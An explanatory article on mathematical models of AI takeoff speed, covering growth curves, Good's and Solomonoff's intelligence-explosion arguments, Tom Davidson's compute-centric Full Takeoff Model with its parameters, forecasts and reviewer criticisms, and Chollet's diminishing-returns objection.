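# AI takeoff models: why growth in them speeds up, slows down and levels off

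## Growth curves and the self-improvement loop

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it and more. Its start and end points vary between models. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to when it could automate 100%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones, including the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

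The length of a takeoff matters because it determines how long everyone else has to react. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a rapid takeoff could speed up AI development relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand what is happening.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. The models are built around a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe two routes for this loop. In one, AI that automates more tasks earns more and attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. In the other, AI speeds up hardware research, which makes computation cheaper and lets developers train better AI. A third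 route is through software, where AI helps to write the code and find the algorithms for its successor. The blogger Scott Alexander, explaining Davidson's work in Astral Codex Ten in 2023, supposed that a coding assistant of the time did 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AI able to do everything a human researcher does would by definition do 100%.

To put the loop into an equation, a modeller needs a number for "better AI". Davidson used effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a company doubles the computation in a training run and its researchers find algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute quadruples. Davidson assumed that more effective compute means more capable AI, and that more capable AI can automate more tasks. This puts every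 system, past and future, on a single scale, which is convenient but also a large assumption.

The other basic quantity is the doubling time, or how long something takes to double. When growth comes in steps, Ord's formula divides the length of a step by the number of doublings in it, so a quantity that quadruples in two years has a doubling time of one year. Growth curves differ in how their doubling time changes.

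### Four growth curves

Write A for whatever is growing, and dA/dt for the rate at which it grows. Much of the recent work on self-improving AI, Ord observes, uses some version of one equation:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A feeds into further growth. (Ord's own letter for the exponent is r, which takeoff modellers also use for the returns to software research, a different quantity.)

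When p is 0, the level of A has no effect on its growth, so A rises by the same amount every year. If A starts at 1, then A = 1 + kt. This is linear growth, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

When p is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in a population with steady birth and death rates. The solution is the exponential curve A = e^(kt). The percentage growth rate stays constant, as does the doubling time, which is about 0.69/k.

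When p is 2, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A. The solution is a hyperbola, A = 1/(1 − kt). Unlike the other two curves, it becomes infinite at a finite time, t = 1/k, when the denominator reaches zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word.

None of these curves has a ceiling. The logistic curve, or S-curve, gets one from an extra term that holds growth back:

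dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term is tiny and growth is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then falls toward zero as A approaches K. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) gives one reason knowledge might grow this way. If the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones are harder to reach.

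The table starts all four curves at 1, growing at an initial 10% a year, and gives the logistic curve a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.45 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.70 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | – | 7.08 |
| 40 | 5 | 54.6 | – | 36.5 |
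| 60 | 7 | 403 | – | 81.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

The hyperbola takes 5 years to double the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and most of its growth happens in the last few months before year 10. The exponential and logistic columns stay within 1% of each other for the whole first decade, so someone with ten years of slightly noisy data could not tell whether growth would level off at 100 or continue indefinitely.

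An exponent of 2 is an extreme case. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date, for any exponent above 1, and that the date gets later as the exponent falls towards 1. At the table's starting rate of 10% a year, growth reaches infinity after 10 years with an exponent of 2, after 100 years with 1.1 and after 1,000 years with 1.01. For anyone concerned with the next few decades, how far the exponent exceeds 1 therefore matters at least as much as whether it does.

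A narrow range of curves lies between the exponential and the hyperbola. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, the doubling time keeps shrinking and A overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date. Ord reports that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought this form more plausible than the hyperbola because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

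The shape of a curve can also depend on the choice of measure. In Ord's chess example, Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength that determines the odds of one player beating another. A program whose strength doubles every year gains the same number of Elo points every year, so an analyst could fairly call its progress exponential in strength or linear in Elo. Whether a quantity reaches infinity depends less on the measure, because if A grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

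### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that AI might improve itself at a runaway pace is much older than the models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition, though the novelist Vernor Vinge kept it when quoting the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993).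 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He begins with a machine that humans designed and that is better than humans at designing machines. It can design a machine better than any that humans can design, and since humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and so on. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems and that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest.

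Even granting all that, Good's argument does not establish how far machines would improve or how long each would take to design the next. A series of machines can keep getting better without getting very far, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson wrote on the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each further improvement. He thought we knew far too little to rule that out.

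Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied that enhanced intelligence was unnecessary, because computers that speed up their own improvement would outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply it rose. His reply rests on a calculation that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

### Solomonoff's calculation

In its simplest form the calculation involves a single resource, computing speed, which feeds on itself. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AI researchers, as capable as the humans and running on those same computers, take over the job. The next doubling still takes two years of thinking. But once it has happened the researchers think twice as fast, so they get through the following two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three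 months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Speed passes every finite level before the four years are up. It follows the hyperbola again, with k equal to ¼, so speed is 1/(1 − t/4), which is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half.

Ord credits this version to Solomonoff. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the underlying argument but quotes the halving sequence from Yudkowsky. The original used different numbers and a slightly different mechanism. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and reasoned that the halving time would drop to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The growth in his model comes from adding researchers, not from the same researchers thinking faster as in the halving sequence.

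Solomonoff wrote this as a pair of equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and AIs, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The upper equation turns money into researchers: R is annual spending on AI, and the community grows by that spending times what each dollar buys. R equals 1 when a year's spending, at starting prices, would add as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The lower equation turns researchers into cheaper computing, with the percentage rate of improvement proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community working alone would double x every four years. Combining the two gives

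dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the equation is the hyperbolic one with an exponent of 2. With a fixed number of researchers, x would grow only exponentially, and with fixed prices, c would grow only linearly. Combined, the two original equations make c reach infinity in finite time for any positive level of spending.

The date depends on R. Solomonoff gave 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices account for most of the progress.

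To apply the equation, Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. After forty more years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from that point gives R = 0.1, and the equation then reaches infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff did not expect that to happen, but thought it very likely that the research community would by then be at least 100 times its original size.

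### What the calculation leaves out

The weakest assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Hanson (1996) answered Yudkowsky by asking for an argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, and added that computer power and smartness are different things. The history of chips supports Hanson's doubt about the doublings, since Ord notes that they have required growing amounts of labour and capital. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, so the doublings would stay two years apart and growth would be exponential. If the increase were smaller, computer power would still reach infinity in finite time, but later.

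In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity should be much more than n times as productive. He reasoned that two scientists who can only talk to each other share ideas through a very narrow channel, whereas the parts of one large machine have rapid access to everything the other parts are doing. The economic growth models used in modern takeoff work usually assume the reverse, that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

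The tidy series also speeds up only thinking, but chips have to be made in factories, and AI research needs experiments and long training runs as well as ideas. In the sceptics' scenario, as Alexander describes it, a few thousand AI researchers do all the work possible without a new training run or a new factory, and the rest sit idle until one arrives. Solomonoff's equations include money, but at a constant rate, and they assume that it can always buy more researchers at the current price of computing.

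Physics also puts some ceiling on computing speed, and each step takes some minimum time. The series is least believable on this last point. Its tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and its twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes, people or machines would have to design a new generation of computers, manufacture it and move the researchers onto it.

### Why modellers still use curves that reach infinity

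Solomonoff knew that the infinity was an artefact. He explained that infinities like this in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was the continued exponential fall in computing costs. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field today believes in a literal infinity. Chalmers also expects the laws of physics to limit growth, though perhaps only after speed and intelligence have gone far beyond the human range.

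Sandberg notes that economic growth theorists often choose equations that rule out explosive growth, on the ground that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, since it requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time, and a model can describe the present and near future well and then fail. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists treat them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. Rejecting every curve that eventually fails would also mean rejecting exponential growth. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so its use of resources cannot grow exponentially forever.

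This has already happened with world population. Several researchers fitted it to a hyperbola and claimed a good fit. The curve describes a long stretch of history decently, but the observed numbers have departed from it since 1970.

Ord makes a similar case for AI. Hyperbolic growth may follow the true path closely until it nears some upper bound, and then fit worse and worse. Because a hyperbola climbs steeply, a model that holds only briefly could still cover an enormous range of capability if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. If the plateau is close, the same equation fails almost at once. Sandberg would judge such a model mostly by how well it fits observed past and present growth, and much less by how it breaks down near the singular date.

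## What the takeoffspeeds model assumes

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model puts the feedback loop inside a small simulation of the world economy, which anyone can run at takeoffspeeds.com. Epoch AI coded the model, and its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site's playground, where visitors enter their own parameters and see how the forecasts change. Growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research and slows wherever Davidson added a limit, so the shape of the curve at any date depends on which effect is stronger. The simulation has no single growth equation of the form dA/dt = kAᵖ.

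Before any of the economics, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) makes one large assumption, which is that some amount of computation would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the algorithms of 2020. AGI here means AI, in one system or many, that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next.

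### One time step

According to Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, or formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes physical capital, human labour, effective compute and the current level of automation as inputs. In software research, the chips that run experiments take the place of machines and equipment. The modeller sets the paths of population and general productivity in advance.

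Each time step goes roughly like this:

1. Multiply the money spent on the largest training run by the computation each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. This gives the effective compute of that run.
2. Look up the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with that much effective compute can do. AI takes over a task once it can do it and there are enough chips to replace everyone now doing it. The supply of chips for running AI rarely holds this up.
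3. Spread the human workers evenly over the remaining tasks and calculate the output of all three production functions.
4. Use those outputs to set up the next step. More goods and services mean more capital and more money for chips. Hardware research makes computation cheaper, and software research makes better use of it.

Because the factors in the first step multiply, their growth rates add. If spending on the largest run grows at 30% a year, computation per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%, effective compute grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously. A millionfold increase then takes about 13 years.

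Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simplified formula to show how research passes from people to AI:

I = L¹⁻ᶠ × Cᶠ

Here I is the research input, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. When f is 0, research input depends only on the number of human researchers. When f is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the research input, which is the self-feeding case Solomonoff studied.

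The formula also shows roughly when the loop starts to matter. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of research input. Davidson expected human investment in software research to grow at 25% a year, so AI contributes more than extra hiring once it has automated a quarter of the tasks. For money spent on chips, the crossover comes at about 45%, mostly because physical capital accounts for half of the output of goods and services and AI cannot replace it. The model itself uses a formula with bottlenecks, which raises the thresholds. Davidson thought 35% was more realistic for software.

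### The main settings

The best-guess run sets the training requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation). Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated training requirements partly by comparison with brains and evolution, gave a median of 10³⁵ FLOP for AI that would transform the economy. Davidson added a factor of ten because AGI is a harder target. The resulting requirement is roughly 300 billion times the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in the largest training run that Davidson knew of in July 2022. Better algorithms can cover part of that gap because the requirement is measured in *effective* compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as well as physical computation.

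The next setting is the distance AI has to travel during takeoff. Davidson guessed that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, which puts the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP. The evidence for this gap is thin and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
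- Extrapolations of language-model benchmarks suggested that AI would solve some of them about four orders of magnitude before others. Real jobs are more varied than benchmarks, so the gap for jobs should be wider.
- Studies of people suggest that a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as Davidson put it, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which implies a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.

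Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. An unnamed reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought this was the weakest part of the work. The reviewer argued that progress within one skill is weak evidence about the gap between skills, since AI had already passed the best human Go players while barely starting on other work. Comparisons between brains give a lower bound at best, because human minds are all built alike and AI has very different strengths. The reviewer thought that if several methods each give a lower bound, the estimate should use the highest, whereas Davidson had in effect averaged them. If so, the real gap is probably wider than 10,000-fold and takeoff slower than the model predicts. The reviewer would have put most weight on the differences between tasks.

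Software returns, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson started from ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on it halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 52% a year, while inputs to computer-vision research grew by about 20% a year. The ratio of these growth rates is roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, because researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would probably be less efficient at something nobody had done before. Both values are above 1, the threshold above which AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up their own progress. The halving is a judgement, and without it the model reaches AGI about three years earlier. Hardware returns are much higher, at 5.2, because computation per dollar on graphics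 chips grew by 28% a year from 2006 to 2022 while cumulative research spending grew by only 5.4% a year.

The last important setting is what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point at which governments and companies grasp how much AI is worth. In the best-guess run, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson values at about $3 trillion a year. After wake-up, spending on hardware research grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and spending on software research grows 25% instead of 20%. Worldwide spending on AI chips grows about 22% a year, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

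At wake-up, the growth rate of spending jumps but the level of spending does not, which makes an early surge in hardware progress unlikely. Research returns depend on the cumulative total of all past research, which responds slowly. If annual spending switched from 5% to 17% growth overnight, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson worried that leaving out a one-off jump in hardware spending made the forecast too cautious.

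### The automation schedule

The user of the playground chooses how much effective compute it takes to automate 20% and 100% of tasks. The code calculates the other requirements from the ratio between these two, called the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, which is about 3.7 for a gap of 10,000, and divides the 100% requirement by powers of that root. The fourth power gives the requirement for 50% automation, the seventh gives 20%, the power 8.5 gives 10%, the power 9.5 gives 5%, and the power 10.5 gives the point where automation begins. The code interpolates between these points.

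This has an odd consequence for anyone who changes their mind about the hardest tasks only. Suppose a user decides that language models will be enough for the first 20% of tasks but that the rest will need reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. That can be far more expensive. AlphaStar, a reinforcement-learning system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took some 20,000 times as much computation to train. The user therefore raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and widens the gap to 10⁷, which leaves the 20% mark where it was. The formula gives these requirements, written as powers of ten:

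| Share of tasks automated | Best guess (AGI 10³⁶, gap 10⁴) | Harder final tasks (AGI 10³⁹, gap 10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins | 30.0 | 28.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 |

Every entry below 20% falls. The requirement for 6% automation, which triggers wake-up, drops about tenfold, and the surge in investment arrives roughly 2.4 years earlier. The formula stretches the schedule in both directions from the 20% mark, so making the last tasks harder also makes the first ones easier, even though the user's beliefs about easy tasks haven't changed.

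One critic rewrote the code so that each early threshold is a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement and no longer depends on the gap. With the harder final tasks in the table, takeoff lasts 11 years in this version, compared with about 8.6 under Davidson's formula. The results also differ in the opposite case, where a clever trick turns 20% automation into full automation with almost no extra computation. Under Davidson's formula, the trick delays wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by a little over one. In the rewritten code, it brings AGI forward by 3.4 years and does not change the date of wake-up.

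Davidson replied that the link is reasonable: if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, that is some reason to expect the same below it. This is fair as a default, but it ties together two judgements that a user may want to make separately. It also does not fit Davidson's own views very well. He has said that he expects the distance from 1% to 20% automation to be about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, or larger, but in the best-guess schedule it is less than half as large. Changing the schedule to match his stated view moves the model's AGI date a little over two years earlier.

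The same critic doubted one of the lessons Davidson drew from the model, that a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. The reasoning is that a wide gap lets useful AI arrive early and help build its successors. This holds in the playground when the user changes only the gap. When Davidson tried it, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three. But whatever makes takeoff slow in the real world would probably change other settings too. If some tasks are hard to automate, unautomated work may also hold research back more than Davidson assumed, and running AI for longer may be a poorer substitute for training a bigger one. With those settings changed as well, the playground gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

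### What slows growth down

The model assumes diminishing returns in both software and hardware research. With software returns of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.74 times as much research as the one before. With hardware returns of 5.2, each doubling takes only about 1.14 times as much. The model also applies the usual penalty for researchers duplicating each other's work. Davidson roughly guesses that doubling the number of researchers in a year multiplies the useful input by about 1.6. This penalty ranked third among the parameters that most affect takeoff speed, behind the AGI requirement and the gap and ahead of software returns.

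A second group of constraints on growth comes from work that AI cannot do. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. Human workers move to the other half, which doubles the labour on each remaining task, and AI at least doubles the work done on its own half, so output at least doubles. Running more copies of the AI raises output further, but never beyond eight times the starting level. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by somewhere between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The upper limit is just under 2 at 20% automation and 64 at 75%. The exponent of 3 follows from Davidson's best guess that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how well one task can make up for another, is about 0.67. Other modellers dispute this value.

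In the model, physical capital remains a bottleneck even after AI automates all cognitive work, because a fixed share of tasks requires it. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research is similarly limited by the computation available for experiments.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also caps spending as a share of world output, so spending that reaches a cap can still grow with the economy. The cap on chip spending is 10%. The largest training run can use at most about a tenth of the world's computation, which works out at 1% of world output. Hardware research is capped at 3%, though Davidson's summary gives 1%. In most simulations, AGI arrives before spending on chips or training runs reaches its cap. At 17% growth a year, spending on hardware research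 would take about 20 years to rise from $70 billion a year to the roughly $2.5 trillion that the 3% cap allowed.

Chips also take time to make. Better software improves every existing chip at once, but a better chip design helps only once factories have made enough of the new chips. The model therefore tracks the stock of chips separately from each year's production, and it has an optional delay between designing a chip and manufacturing it, to allow time to upgrade or build plants. The 22% growth in chip spending after wake-up also reflects the difficulty of expanding plants. Davidson based it on how fast the chipmaker TSMC had grown, how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and economic growth, includes adjustment costs for expanding computing and other capital.

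The model leaves out some things that would slow takeoff, including the delay between developing AI and putting it to use, and the time workers need to move from automated tasks to new ones. It also leaves out training data, which could slow takeoff or speed it up depending on how fast the supply can grow. AI in the model speeds up hardware and software research but no other science, so the model omits the economic growth that discoveries in other fields would add.

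### Where the curves level off

Davidson's report sets a physical limit for hardware and another for software, at which research returns are zero and further progress is impossible. Returns fall by the same amount with every order of magnitude of progress toward the limit. For example, if hardware starts six orders of magnitude below its limit with returns of 2, returns are 1 after three orders of magnitude of progress.

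Under that rule, if cumulative research grows at a steady percentage rate, the gap between the logarithm of software efficiency and the logarithm of its ceiling shrinks by a constant fraction each year. Efficiency then follows a Gompertz curve, which resembles a logistic curve but is asymmetric. It starts out close to exponential, its percentage growth rate falls steadily, and it levels off at the ceiling.

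When AI does the research and better software means more AI researchers, this feedback loop makes growth accelerate in the early part of the curve. With a fixed number of chips and no other bottleneck, growth can keep accelerating only while returns stay above 1. Software returns start at 1.25 and fall to 1 a fifth of the way to the ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude, so a loop that runs on software alone would stop accelerating by then. Hardware returns start at 5.2. In Davidson's simplified version they need to exceed about 1.4, because physical capital does 30% of the work, and they stay above that level for roughly 70% of the distance. In practice, delays in making chips would slow hardware progress well before then.

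In the playground, this levelling off happens beyond the period that most users care about. Davidson found that ceilings make little difference to the results as long as the hardware limit is at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. At the 2022 rental price he quotes, a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷, so even that limit is more than seven orders of magnitude away. The years before full automation look nothing like the top of an S-curve. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, across the 2023 simulations:

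| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All three doubling times keep shrinking, so growth is super-exponential throughout the decade. World output probably grows too fast in the model, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model assumes that everyone uses new AI immediately. The share of tasks that AI has automated rises faster and faster until it reaches 100%, instead of leveling off gradually as an S-curve would. Under the best-guess schedule, the first tenfold increase in effective compute after automation begins automates about 9% of tasks, and the last automates about 22%.

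The Full Takeoff Model is not sigmoidal between 20% and 100% automation, the range it was built to describe. Further out, hardware and software each follow an S-shaped path to a ceiling. Effective compute has no ceiling, because companies can keep buying chips with a share of a growing economy after chips and algorithms stop improving. How long the steep part lasts beyond full automation depends on where the user sets the ceilings. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress alone would keep accelerating after AGI until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude, and he expected superintelligence within a year.

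### The 2023 forecasts

In a Monte Carlo simulation, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different settings. For each run, it drew most parameters from a range between a conservative value and an aggressive one, with Davidson's best guess in the middle, and drew the training requirement from a distribution based on Cotra's. The draws were correlated, so a high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap. Epoch redrew any set that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which removed many of the widest gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

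The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson's summary of June 2023 has slightly different medians, 2043 and 2.9 years. It also reports a second set of simulations with a much lower training requirement, a median of about 10³¹ FLOP where the main set used about 10³⁶:

| | Main set | Lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|
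| Full automation possible, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| Median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff in years, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The single run with best-guess settings gave 2044 at first, with a takeoff of about five years. Davidson built up the five-year figure in stages. Simple arithmetic on rising investment gives a takeoff of eight years. A full simulation of the same investment, with bottlenecks, lengthens it to 12. Including AI's help with research and production shortens it to five.

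The date then moved because of one more setting, which lets AI make up for less training by thinking for longer, as it often can. Researchers at OpenAI found that having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could train an AGI with 10³⁶ FLOP, the world would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it, so there would be plenty of spare computation to use in place of training. The reviewer urged Davidson to switch this trade-off on because the results were so sensitive to it and companies would almost certainly use it. Switching it on brought AGI about five years closer, and the best-guess run on the site then gave about 2036 for 20% automation and 2040 for full automation.

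Davidson adjusted the model's output. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, to allow for sudden jumps in ability, and he lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%, to allow for the missing delays. His own median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

All these figures are now out of date, and the dates in the 2040s depend on the 10³⁶ requirement. A lower requirement brings every date closer. In the table above, a median of about 10³¹ brings full automation to 2033 or 2034 and shortens takeoff to 1.7 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, set the training requirement even lower, at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, cut the gap to 100 and restored software returns to the 2.5 that the ImageNet data had suggested. With these settings, the playground showed AI automating 4%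 of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with growth heading for infinity in mid-2028. Kokotajlo pointed out that the smaller gap follows from the lower requirement, because if AGI needs less computation, it is closer to today's AI.

The difference between 2028 and 2044 comes almost entirely from inputs that nobody can measure directly. Both runs use the same model structure and the same mechanisms for slowing growth.

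### Objections to the structure

The reviewer thought that the form of the equations could be wrong, as well as the numbers. The model calculates effective compute by multiplying hardware by software, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. One comparison of two neural-network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that underlies modern language models, suggests that the saving can grow with scale. The computation an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's own. If that trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the model would miss a factor of about 150 in software progress, and three such breakthroughs before AGI would multiply to a factor of several million. This extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude from one pair of designs, so the exact factor means little, but it does show how much depends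 on the assumption that hardware and software simply multiply.

The missing delays matter because growth can head for infinity only if the time between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, as with Solomonoff's series. Davidson had dealt with delays indirectly, by counting towards his 20% and 100% marks only tasks that organisations could profitably hand to AI within a year. This narrows the gap between the two marks. He also expected delays to be short in AI research and chipmaking, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. The reviewer replied that a narrower gap may shorten takeoff by the right amount but still give a completely different path. The reviewer thought Davidson should either argue that the delays vanish as AGI approaches or put them in the model.

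Another objection is that the model's list of tasks is fixed, but automation tends to create new jobs, and AI may be bad at some of them. Davidson suggested that users could allow for this by counting future tasks in the AGI requirement and by making unautomated work a tighter bottleneck. But the requirement would then depend on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate. The reviewer also would not have been shocked if some prompting trick or new architecture had carried AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The model can represent such a breakthrough only as a very narrow gap or a burst of ordinary software progress.

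Sandberg judged growth models by how well they fit the past. Davidson fitted the research returns to past data, but nobody has tested the whole simulation this way, and the reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution from 1750. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it reproduced the following ten years, and also picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model makes one such prediction, that 32% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2026. With Davidson's original settings, 2026 falls well before wake-up.

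## Diminishing returns to research

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that each improvement in AI takes more research than the last. Some skeptics think this alone makes an intelligence explosion very unlikely.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because it produces the computers, instruments and methods that scientists use to do more science, yet its progress has not exploded. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, but he estimated that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, so exponentially growing effort has produced roughly steady progress. According to a summary of the essay in Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising as civilisation and AI advance, but linearly, like the rest of science.

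Chollet gave several reasons for this pattern. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries and leave the harder ones for later researchers, and sharing results and working together become harder as the field grows. Both effects are real, and modellers use a parameter for each.

The claim that progress has been steady is harder to assess, because there is no agreed unit for progress in physics. As with Ord's chess ratings, the shape of the curve depends on the scale, so the same history of exponentially growing effort can show either linear or exponential progress.

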